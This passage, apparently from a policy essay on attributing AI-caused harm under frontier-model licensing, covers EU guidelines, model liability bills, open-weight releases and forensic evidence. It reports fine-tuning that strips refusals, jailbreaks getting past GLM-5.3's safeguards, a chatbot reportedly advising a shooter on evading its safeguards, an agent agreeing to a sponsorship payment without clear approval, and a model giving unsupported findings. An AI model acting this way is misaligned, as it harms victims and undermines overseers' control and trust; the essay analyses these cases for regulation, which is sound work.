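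A new provider has to document only its own modification, but if the original model carried systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The guidelines justify this because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. They therefore use compute as a proxy for foreseeability, but it is a poor one, as the experiment with ten examples shows. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and according to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

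Two details of the guidelines are more useful for attribution. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified it, and the developer would often have that control. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to other companies. A developer therefore cannot use it to disown a model it fine-tuned itself.

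The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Separate rules cover AI systems built for high-risk uses such as hiring, and Article 25 of the Act can shift a provider's duties to a deployer. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed most of those rules until December 2027 or August 2028.

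### Two bills from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted two model bills for state legislatures. They contain the most detailed rules on changed models, though neither bill is about licensing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party has made a "substantial alteration". The alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behavior or risk in a way that was "not reasonably foreseeable" to the developer when it released or last updated the model. It must also be the proximate cause of the harm. The developer has to prove that both points are more likely true than not. If it does, whoever altered the model becomes the manufacturer with respect to that harm.

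Substantial alteration never includes "routine fine-tuning", prompt engineering, deployment that the developer's documentation contemplates, or any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". The last item could eliminate the exception in practice, because every developer knows that a customer with the weights can teach a model new skills, even if the developer doesn't know which ones. As with New York's abandoned "probable consequence" test, the result depends on how specifically a court describes the foreseeable event.

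Under another clause of the bill, if several frontier developers contributed to a model, each is a manufacturer, including the developer of the base model and any that "conducted material capability enhancement". The bill's definition of a frontier developer is broad enough to cover many fine-tuners, but the bill does not specify whether the exception for substantial alteration still protects the original developer when the fine-tuner is also a manufacturer. It presumably does, since the exception would otherwise have little use.

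The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, has no such exception. It would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths, $1 billion in property damage within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" would be liable for the whole loss and could then seek contributions from the others. The chain includes developers of any base model from which the harmful model was derived "through fine-tuning, distillation, retrieval-augmentation, or other post-training modification". It excludes only developers whose contribution was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause.

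The ARCH Act defines a frontier developer more narrowly, as someone who has conducted a training run above 10^26 operations and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. An ordinary fine-tuner, deployer or accredited university therefore owes nothing under the Act as long as it is independent of the developers in the chain, though other laws would still apply to it. FLI's stated reason is that developers use contracts to pass liability to companies with little ability to test the models. That is a fair argument for making developers compensate victims, but it is less persuasive when the fine-tuner knew exactly what it was adding.

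### Adding a skill and exposing one

Suppose an engineering firm licenses the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The firm fine-tunes the model to help inspect water-pump controllers, using 10^23 operations at a cost of about $100,000. A customer of the firm then uses the model to attack a city's waterworks, causing $600 million in damage. Besides the issues that any malicious use raises, the regulator has to decide whether the firm or the developer should answer for the harm.

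It could build a harmless copy of the waterworks and have three versions of the model attack it 100 times each. The table gives invented results for two possible base models.

| Version tested | If fine-tuning added the skill | If fine-tuning exposed the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Original model as released | 0 successes | 1 success |
| Original model with its refusals removed | 2 successes | 58 successes |
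| Model after the firm's fine-tuning | 60 successes | 60 successes |

The middle row is the important one because a regulator that compared only the first and last rows would conclude in both cases that the firm had created the danger. To fill it in, the regulator has to make the original model willing to help without teaching it anything about waterworks, for example by training it to agree to unrelated requests.

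In the first case, the original model had little ability to attack a waterworks, even when it didn't refuse. It gained that skill from the firm's training data, perhaps a private collection of flaws in pump controllers. The developer's general training was still necessary, since the data would have been useless to a much weaker model, but that is true of any skill that someone adds to a model. The developer should keep its license unless it ignored signs of what the firm was doing.

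In the second case, the skill came from the developer. Fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, though the firm may have used only harmless data such as maintenance manuals. Both companies contributed, because the attack required a model that had the skill and would use it. The developer's likely lapse was relying on refusals when it should have known that a small amount of fine-tuning could remove them. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, hidden capabilities still count, so a provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

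The four rules do not all distinguish between these cases:

| Rule | Fine-tuning added the skill | Fine-tuning exposed the skill |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer has the duties, if the copy counts as a derivative | Same |
| EU guidelines | Developer under the compute criterion; the firm could be a provider if the Commission looks at the change in capabilities | Developer under the compute criterion; the firm could be a provider if the Commission looks at the change in risk |
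| FLI product liability bill | Firm, if the developer proves an unforeseeable alteration that was the proximate cause | Probably the developer |
| ARCH Act | Developer, unless its contribution was too remote; firm exempt | Developer; firm exempt |

The firm used 0.05 percent of the original training compute, far below the thresholds in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines, whether it added the skill or only removed the refusals. SB 1047 could still have distinguished these cases indirectly, because it required reasonable care and a testing procedure that assessed the risks of later modifications. A developer that had carried out such tests would have a good defense if the firm added the skill, but a poor one if the developer's own tests had found that the model already had the skill and refused to use it.

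FLI's substantial-alteration rule fits a license review best, with two changes. The regulator should drop the blanket exclusion for routine fine-tuning, since routine methods can add exceptional capabilities. It should also define the foreseeable event as the addition of a specific capability, such as attacking industrial equipment, because it is always foreseeable that someone might teach the model something. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, which has the original weights and can run the test in the middle row.

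If the regulator finds that the firm added the skill, the firm may have no license to reopen. A legislature could solve this problem by requiring a license from anyone who trains a listed dangerous capability into a model, however little computing power that takes. Otherwise, the regulator would be tempted to act against the developer simply because the developer is the only company under its authority.

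Real results will often fall between the two cases. If the original model with its refusals removed succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the developer supplied a substantial part of the skill and the firm roughly doubled the success rate. The regulator should then review the developer's license because of the capability it released and impose conditions on what the firm may add, without trying to divide responsibility for the damage between them.

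## How should harm from open-weight copies be attributed?

In the waterworks case, the regulator could compare the engineering firm's model with the original because it knew where the firm got the weights. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download them without signing a contract, so the regulator may not know whose model an attacker used, let alone who changed it.

### What the developer gives up

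A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards, and withdraw the model. It permanently loses all these options once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Training the model before release to refuse dangerous requests helps little, because fine-tuning can often remove the refusals easily. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, but Ramakrishnan notes that they have not succeeded and that it is unclear whether they ever will.

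Tests of two models from the Beijing company Z.ai show that little protection may remain. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers published the paper for Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells Claude.

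Accidental harm is also harder to correct. If a model turns out to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, its developer can retrain the version it hosts, but not the copies other people run.

### Judging the release

Suppose the criminal with the crashing worm downloads model A, trains away its refusals, and repairs the worm on his own computer. No safeguard would have survived on his copy, so the review should judge the last relevant decision A's developer made, which was to publish the weights.

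If three criminals use copies of A over three years, the developer has still made only one decision, which was to release the weights. A regulator that counted three lapses would mostly penalize the developer for having a popular model. The later harms are, however, evidence about that decision. If the developer had concluded that A could not repair self-spreading code, three worms repaired with A suggest that its testing was poor.

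The regulator should consider what the developer knew, or could have learned, when it published the weights. It should check whether the developer tested the model with its refusals removed, what risk the model added beyond existing risks, and whether a more cautious release would have achieved most of the same benefits. Ramakrishnan describes two such options. In a structured release, trusted researchers get the weights while the public uses a hosted version. In a staged release, the people who defend important systems get access before everyone else.

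Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was letting only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By late September the weights were public. If Z.ai had held a license, a regulator would have wanted to know what those partners had found and whether software makers had had time to fix it.

A developer can still make mistakes after the release. It may learn of a dangerous use and warn nobody, or publish a stronger version without new tests. The regulator can judge those decisions separately from the original release. But the most useful time to examine an open-weight release is before it happens, so a licensing law should require specific permission to publish a frontier model's weights.

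### Five years of strict liability

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on strict liability for catastrophic harm, would hold developers that publish a model's weights liable for harm from copies. They would be liable for all "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release and results from any deployment of the model or of any model derived from it. The bill is about damages, but a licensing law could use the same rule to decide which harms count against a developer's license.

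Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes its weights in January 2027. In October 2028, attackers fine-tune a copy and use it to black out a region for a week. The blackout is a catastrophic harm under the bill because it significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer could presumably have foreseen that someone would use a model with strong hacking skills to attack a power grid. It is therefore liable, even if it tested the model carefully and had good reasons to publish it.

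If the blackout happens in March 2032, during the sixth year after release, the open-weight rule seems no longer to apply. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes this responsibility as lasting "for five years after release". But the bill also makes frontier developers strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". This general rule has no time limit and does not mention foreseeability, and the bill's "chain of development" expressly includes a developer that released the weights.

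A victim could try to sue under the general rule in the sixth year, after the open-weight rule's five years have passed. A court would have good reason to refuse, because the open-weight rule would have no purpose if the general rule already covered the same cases. The developer could also argue that its contribution was too remote in time. The victim could still sue for negligence, which the bill leaves in place, but would have to prove that publishing the weights was careless. If the drafters intend the five years as a limit, they should say so in the bill.

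Whether harm falls within the open-weight rule's period depends on when the harm occurs rather than when the model was used. If the attackers used the model to plant malicious code in 2028 and triggered it in 2032, the blackout would fall outside that period.

If attackers used an open-weight model to cause a blackout in the sixth year after its release, that would be weak evidence about the developer in a license review. The attackers would probably have had better free models to choose from by then, and the people and methods behind the release may have changed. But if the investigation uncovers test results from 2026 that the developer hid, the regulator should act on the concealment however old it is. A licensing law could presume that harm more than five years after release does not reopen a license, with an exception for concealment. Five years may be too long for hacking, since defenders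 keep fixing the flaws that older models can find, and too short for biological weapons.

### The incentive to release without logs

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove whose model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan argues that this requirement can reward the riskier kind of release. A developer that hosts its model can keep logs, which may later connect the model to an attack. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but victims will often be unable to show that the attackers used that developer's model.

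The table illustrates this with invented figures for a possible attack that would do $1 billion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer's expected damages equal the chance of the attack times the chance that victims can identify the model times $1 billion. Under negligence law, the victims also have to persuade a jury that the release was careless.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
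| Chance of the attack | 2% | 4% |
| Chance that victims can identify the model | 90% | 20% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $18 million | $8 million |
| Chance that a jury finds the release careless | 20% | 90% |
| Expected damages under negligence law | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |

Publishing the weights doubles the risk to the public, but under strict liability it cuts the developer's expected damages by more than half. Under negligence law, the developer's expected damages are higher if it publishes the weights than if it doesn't, because a jury can hold the decision to release against it. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability lacks this deterrent because it applies equally to careful and reckless releases.

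Negligence law only partly offsets the incentive to publish the weights, though. If the chance of identifying an open model were 5 percent instead of 20, the expected damages under negligence law would fall to $1.8 million, and publishing would again be cheaper. Negligence law also gives little protection when a jury would find both kinds of release equally reasonable.

A license regulator can remove most of this incentive by reviewing the developer's decision to release the model, which it can fault without tracing any attack to the model. If the law allowed a review only after someone had proved which model caused a harm, licensing would favor untraceable releases just as the courts do.

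### Market-share liability

Courts have sometimes let victims recover damages without identifying which company's product hurt them. The best-known decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. Sindell later developed a bladder tumor and alleged that the drug had caused it. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills.

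The court already had a rule from a simpler case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, so the court made both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could clear himself. But that man had sued everyone who could have shot him, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and possibly none of those five had made the pills.

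The court voted four to three to let Sindell's case proceed on a new basis. If she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each would have to pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born. The majority reasoned that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even though it had very probably played no role in the plaintiff's injury.

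### Three models and one worm

Suppose investigators find that the criminal repaired his worm with an open-weight model, but he has wiped his computer. Three models could have done the work. Model A accounts for 60 percent of downloads, B for 30 percent and C for 10 percent. The worm did $100 million in damage.

Under *Sindell*, A's developer would pay $60 million, B's $30 million and C's $10 million. Two of the three developers would pay for an attack that did not involve their models, but these errors tend to cancel out over many cases. If there were 100 such attacks and criminals used the models in proportion to downloads, they would use A in 60 of them, causing $6 billion in damage. A's developer would pay $60 million for each of the 100 attacks, which also comes to $6 billion.

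Errors do not cancel out in this way when the penalty is losing a license, because the regulator cannot revoke part of a license to match A's 60 percent share of the attacks. If it always acted against the most likely model, A's developer would take the blame for all 100 attacks, including the 40 that involved B or C, and the other two developers would never face a review. If it revoked all three licenses after the first attack, two developers would lose their businesses over a crime that did not involve their models.

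The shares may also be wrong. Every company in *Sindell* made DES from an identical formula, so a pill from one was as dangerous as a pill from another, but AI models differ in what they can do. Suppose the regulator removes each model's refusals and has each model try to repair the worm 100 times. A succeeds 5 times, B 10 times and C 60 times. If criminals choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, then out of 1,000 attempts, 600 would use A, 300 would use B and 100 would use C. These would produce 30, 30 and 60 repaired worms.

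| Model | Share of downloads | Payment under *Sindell* | Repairs per 100 tests | Chance that it repaired this worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | $60 million | 5 | 25% |
| B | 30% | $30 million | 10 | 25% |
| C | 10% | $10 million | 60 | 50% |

Model C, the least popular, is now the most likely source. Criminals may also prefer C because it is better at this work, which would make it an even more likely source. Download counts are a poor measure of use. One person can download a model once and run it a million times, while another downloads it every day for automated tests. People also pass copies to each other, and these don't appear in download counts.

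A court could base the payments on the last column instead of downloads, but even a perfect estimate of which model repaired the worm would not show whether its developer had been careful. C's developer may have tested the model thoroughly and had sound reasons to publish it, while A's may not have tested its model at all.

The regulator should therefore review all three releases. This differs from blaming every company that sells a comparable model, because here the criminal may have used any of the three. Technical evidence of a model's origin might later clear some of them. Each developer would have to explain its decision to publish, and the regulator would impose conditions or revoke a license only for faults it found in that decision. This also fairly answers Justice Richardson's objection, since a developer would not be penalized merely for being a possible source.

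### The case for open release

A regulator that looked only at harm would condemn nearly every open release, so it also has to consider the benefits. AISI notes that people can run open models without sending data to the developer and adapt them to particular tasks. A hospital that builds a service on an open model does not have to worry that the developer will change or discontinue the model. Safety researchers also need the weights because, as Ramakrishnan points out, most work on how models function internally is impossible for someone who can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Open release may also reduce the power of a few large companies.

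People who defend computer systems also use these models. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the 2026 breach that involved OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, though their employer competes with the model's maker.

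The evidence on misuse is less clear than the evidence on capability. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits a claim from earlier in the fall that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Lambert, who defends open models, largely stood by the claim on October 30 but had become nervous after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October". Lambert also cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so a working exploit does not cause harm by itself.

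Lambert's observation is good evidence that open models had not yet caused a disaster on the scale of a national blackout, because everyone would have noticed one. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because a thief could have used GLM-5.3 without anybody finding out.

### What revocation can achieve

Revoking a license does not remove copies of a model that is already public. It could even make matters worse if the developer also hosts other models, because revocation would shut down the models the company can monitor for misuse and leave the unsupervised copies running. It would make more sense to suspend the developer's permission to publish weights and let it keep its hosted services. The regulator could also require the developer to share what it knows about the model's abilities with the makers of vulnerable software. Asking websites to stop offering the weights might slow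 casual users, but determined attackers would already have them.

A US license also doesn't bind a company in Beijing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Mythos 5, partly to keep foreigners from using it. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on computer networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

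Strict liability has a similar weakness, because a US victim would struggle to collect damages from a company in China. The cost would fall mainly on US developers, some of which might stop publishing weights. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development.

These objections are strong when the restricted model is no more capable than the best open model already available, but much weaker when it is ahead. In July, AISI estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

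Restricting access to a model can give defenders months to find vulnerabilities before attackers have similar capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complex exploits on its own. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and that GLM-5.3 had strong capabilities of the same kind about five months later. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the model as soon as the defenders did.

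A regulator should judge an open release partly by how many months earlier it gives attackers a dangerous capability. If a US developer published a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro today, attackers would gain almost nothing, so suspending the developer's permission to publish would protect almost nobody. If it published a model as capable as the best closed ones, defenders could have half a year less to prepare, and the regulator would have good reason to reconsider the developer's license even before anyone traced an attack to the model.

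## What evidence is needed, and who has to prove it?

Holding a past harm against a developer, unlike questioning a release, requires evidence that the developer's model played a part. In the case of the worm that destroyed a hospital's records, investigators might have to establish five things:

1. The criminal used AI.
2. The AI was model A, in a particular version.
3. He and the model exchanged particular messages.
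4. He used particular outputs in the worm.
5. Without that help, the hospital would probably have kept its records.

Uncertainty accumulates along such a chain. If investigators are 90 percent sure of each point, assuming the earlier ones are right, they can be only 59 percent sure of all five. At 80 percent each, the figure is 33 percent. A regulator that found each point more likely than not could therefore reach a conclusion that is probably false. A practical advantage of the NESS test is that the regulator needs only the first four points to show that the model contributed.

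### Did the criminal use AI?

The simplest proof is the criminal's account with an AI company, or chats saved on his phone or laptop. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* warns that such conversations can become evidence. If police have neither, they may have to judge from the finished text or code.

Detecting AI-written prose from the text alone works much better than it did in 2025. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97 percent of the entirely AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. It also flagged 0.5 percent of newer news articles that a commercial detector had judged human, though AI may have written some of them.

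The difference between false-positive rates of 0.01 and 0.5 percent matters when police screen many documents. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 10,000 threatening letters and a detector catches 97 of them. At a rate of 0.01 percent, it would also wrongly flag about one letter written by a person. At 0.5 percent, it would wrongly flag about 50, or about a third of all the letters it flagged.

AI-written text is harder to detect when a person and a model wrote the document together. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that a system for locating AI-written passages found 84 percent of them in texts of up to 200 words, but only 15 percent in texts of 2,000 words or more. A model's correction to one line of a computer worm would probably be even harder to detect. Someone who reads a model's advice and acts on it leaves no AI-written text to examine.

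### Which model was it?

Investigators can look for a watermark, which someone deliberately builds into a model's outputs, or a fingerprint, which comes from the model's own characteristics, as *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes them. A watermark exists only if the provider chose to add one, as Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's Behind the Text?*

Ko and colleagues' own fingerprinting method adapts a language model to imitate each of five model families, such as GPT and Claude, and picks the family whose imitation gives the text the highest probability. It was right 99.7 percent of the time on familiar topics and versions, 84.3 percent on new versions, and 74.3 percent when both the topic and the version were new. Investigators will often face that last situation. The method also always picks one of its five families, even if the text came from a sixth.

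Desai and colleagues gave their detectors no list of candidates. The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the right lab for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35 percent of texts from eight other labs. It identified the exact model for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A license review may depend on the model's version, because safeguards change between versions, but writing style is not yet enough to establish the version.

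These errors would also hurt some companies more than others. Fable 5.2 and two other detectors attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, to Claude. That fits Anthropic's reports that the developers of these models trained them on Claude's outputs. Suppose criminals are as likely to use GLM-5.3 as Claude. Out of 100 texts from each, the detector would attribute about 100 Claude texts and at least 89 GLM texts to Claude, so at most 53 percent of the texts it attributed to Claude would be Claude's. Ko and colleagues' method identified the teacher of every distilled model they tested. That helps in finding out who copied whom, but it also means that a match with Claude's style is poor evidence against Anthropic.

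Account records are better evidence, but a deployer's records can name the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 connections from unofficial resellers that claim to provide well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose fingerprint resembled that of a GLM or DeepSeek model. If a criminal's app lists GPT-5, the regulator should check whether OpenAI received a matching request at that time.

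Police may instead find an altered open-weight model on his laptop. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a way to find its parent, the model it was made from. They give the same random prompts to the altered model, the suspected parent and several unrelated models, and compare the first word or word fragment each produces. If the altered model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, they conclude that one derives from the other.

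On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the links the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the real links. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the researchers did not evaluate the test against people trying to defeat it. They warn that heavy fine-tuning or deliberate masking could hide a model's origin.

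### What did the model contribute?

Investigators need a record of the conversation as well as the identity of the model. For incidents involving AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says they need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Without the tool information, they may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored an error message or never received it.

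*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats the log as the main evidence of where an agent departed from its task. In one case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log could show whether the agent asked him to approve the payment.

Chat logs can also change what a developer is accused of. In early December 2026 a California judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep them secret. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September Mother Jones report that the chatbot had advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the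 allegations would cover the chatbot's advice as well as OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police.

Even a complete transcript does not show which answers someone used. In the worm case, investigators could compare A's correction with the final code, check whether the criminal received the correction before he changed the worm, and search his laptop for another source of it.

With agents, it is easy to fill such a gap with a guess. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two AI models examined records of agents doing simulated banking tasks. The models had to work out, for example, which document an agent had cited for the account number it sent money to. The agents cited documents by labels such as "in-3", and in one condition the researchers withheld the table linking labels to documents.

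In 28 cases nobody could answer without that table, but one of the models, Claude Sonnet, gave an unsupported answer in 26 of them. Twenty-two of these unsupported answers happened to be correct, which makes them more dangerous, because an investigator who checked a few would come to trust the model. Both models did better once they had the table, so a developer should preserve such links along with the documents.

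### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Replaying the criminal's messages to model A with a better safeguard can help show whether that safeguard would have made a difference, but a model can respond differently to the same messages. Yun and colleagues report an experiment that reran one incident twice unchanged and twice with an input removed. The incident did not recur in any of the four runs, so the experiment could not show whether the input had mattered.

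Two runs are far too few to rule out an outcome. One that occurs in three quarters of runs will be absent from both about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that an outcome occurs in fewer than one run in 20, investigators would need 59 runs without it. They would also need the original version of the model, its system prompt and settings, and any files or memory it had at the time. A developer that retires a model should therefore keep a working copy.

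A replay also cannot show what the criminal would have done without the model. An uplift trial with similar people may be the best evidence of that.

### Records that expire

The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that this period may run out before anyone notices that an attacker has been gradually corrupting an agent. The Act also does not specify that logs must cover tool calls or changes to an agent's memory.

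Keeping chats as evidence can conflict with privacy. European data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it. That May, a federal court hearing a copyright suit by the New York Times ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, and OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The objection has some merit, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and years of such conversations would attract thieves.

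One compromise is for the developer to keep flagged conversations for years and delete most others quickly, keeping only a hash of each answer. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice nobody can recover a long text from its hash. If police found an answer on the criminal's laptop, the developer could compute its hash and confirm from a match that its model had written the answer. This works only for exact copies, because changing one character changes the hash.

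US law also lets the authorities require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. A licensing law could give the regulator the same power over developers and deployers.

### Records that nobody can put together

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-part procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tests it on ten cases. The procedure worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, but less well when the evidence was incomplete or scattered.

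The procedure's first question is whether AI was a cause. An alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison, was discarded at this step because nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI, and he already knew some toxicology. The procedure also discarded Tumbler Ridge, because it treated ChatGPT as a possible way of detecting the shooter and not as part of the causal chain. That judgment predates the report that the chatbot gave advice on evading its safeguards, and the released logs may show that it was wrong. In another case, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on.

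Gomez and colleagues call the underlying problem "detection asymmetry". A developer can see a dangerous conversation but usually not the harm that follows, and the people who could assess that harm cannot see the conversation. Sharing data between developers would help when a criminal uses several models, but it would not have exposed the Russian influence campaigns among the ten cases, which intelligence work, journalism and outside audits uncovered. The researchers tested their own procedure on a handful of incidents, so the results show how evidence gets lost but not how often.

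### How sure does the regulator have to be?

The law has several levels of proof between a hunch and certainty. The last column of the table suggests how a licensing law might use them.

| Level of proof | Rough meaning | Existing use | Possible use in licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts point to it | Brief police stops | Order companies to preserve and hand over records |
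| Reasonable possibility | Some evidence suggests a causal link | Reporting side effects in US drug trials | Require a report and open a review |
| More likely than not | Probability above 50 percent | Most civil lawsuits | Impose conditions or suspend |
| Clear and convincing | Highly probable | Revoking a doctor's license in California | Revoke |

US federal law does not generally require the highest of these levels to end someone's career. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court let the securities regulator bar a man from the investment business on proof that he had more likely than not committed the violations. Some states use the same standard for doctors. A legislature could still choose a higher standard for revoking a frontier license, because a mistaken revocation would also hurt the developer's customers.

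The regulator should apply the standard separately to the developer's lapse and to the harm. It might have overwhelming evidence that a developer switched off its filter for malicious code, but be able to show only a reasonable possibility that this led to the worm. The lapse might justify strong action by itself, as a drug distributor's failure to report suspicious orders does. The regulator should then say that it is punishing the lapse, without suggesting that it has proved who wrecked the hospital's records.

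### How drug regulators grade causation

Drug regulators have long had to act on single cases with uncertain causes. In US trials of new drugs, a company must report a serious and unexpected adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The rule defines this as evidence that suggests a causal relationship. The company generally has 15 days to report the event, or seven if it was fatal or life-threatening.

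The FDA gives examples of what counts as enough evidence. One case is enough if the event is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as a severe liver injury. One or more cases may be enough if the event is rare in the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon. If the event is common in those people even without the drug, the company compares how often it occurs in the treated group and in a control group.

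For AI, a novice making a nerve agent after long conversations with a model resembles the liver injury, so a single case should be reported. A suicide by one of hundreds of millions of users is closer to the common event, because some users would have died by suicide even without the chatbot. For suicides, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise in the rate of harm. But a regulator should not rely on rates alone, because a chat log may contain evidence that the model helped plan a particular death.

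Once a drug is on the market, its maker must report serious unexpected events whether or not it thinks the drug caused them. Under the rules, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the event. An AI law should include the same provision, since developers will report more freely if their reports can't be treated as admissions.

Many countries grade individual cases using the WHO-UMC categories, which come from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Assessors consider the timing, other possible explanations, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and sometimes whether the problem returned when the patient took it again. The table adapts the six grades to the worm.

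| WHO-UMC grade | Main requirement for a drug | Equivalent evidence about model A |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and stopping the drug helped | A's correction is in the worm, the laptop shows no other source, and replays reproduce the correction |
| Probable | Other explanations are unlikely | The correction matches, but the original version is no longer available for replays |
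| Possible | Timing fits, but something else could explain the event | He asked both A and a hacking forum, and either could have supplied the correction |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable | He first used A after the worm was already working |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data | Another developer has not yet searched its logs |
| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply more | He wiped the laptop and every log has expired |

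The last two grades are the most useful for AI because they separate "we don't know yet" and "we can never know" from "probably not". The ricin case would have been graded "conditional", so someone would have had to review it again. But the Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns that the grades do not measure probability accurately or prove a connection, so "probable" should not automatically satisfy a legal test of more likely than not.

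### Easing the burden of proof

Patricia Zuchowicz began taking the drug Danocrine in 1989, after a naval hospital negligently told her to take twice the maximum recommended dose. She developed a fatal lung disease. Hardly anyone had ever taken that much, so no study could show what the extra dose did. The government argued that her family had not proved that the overdose, rather than the drug at a normal dose, had killed her.

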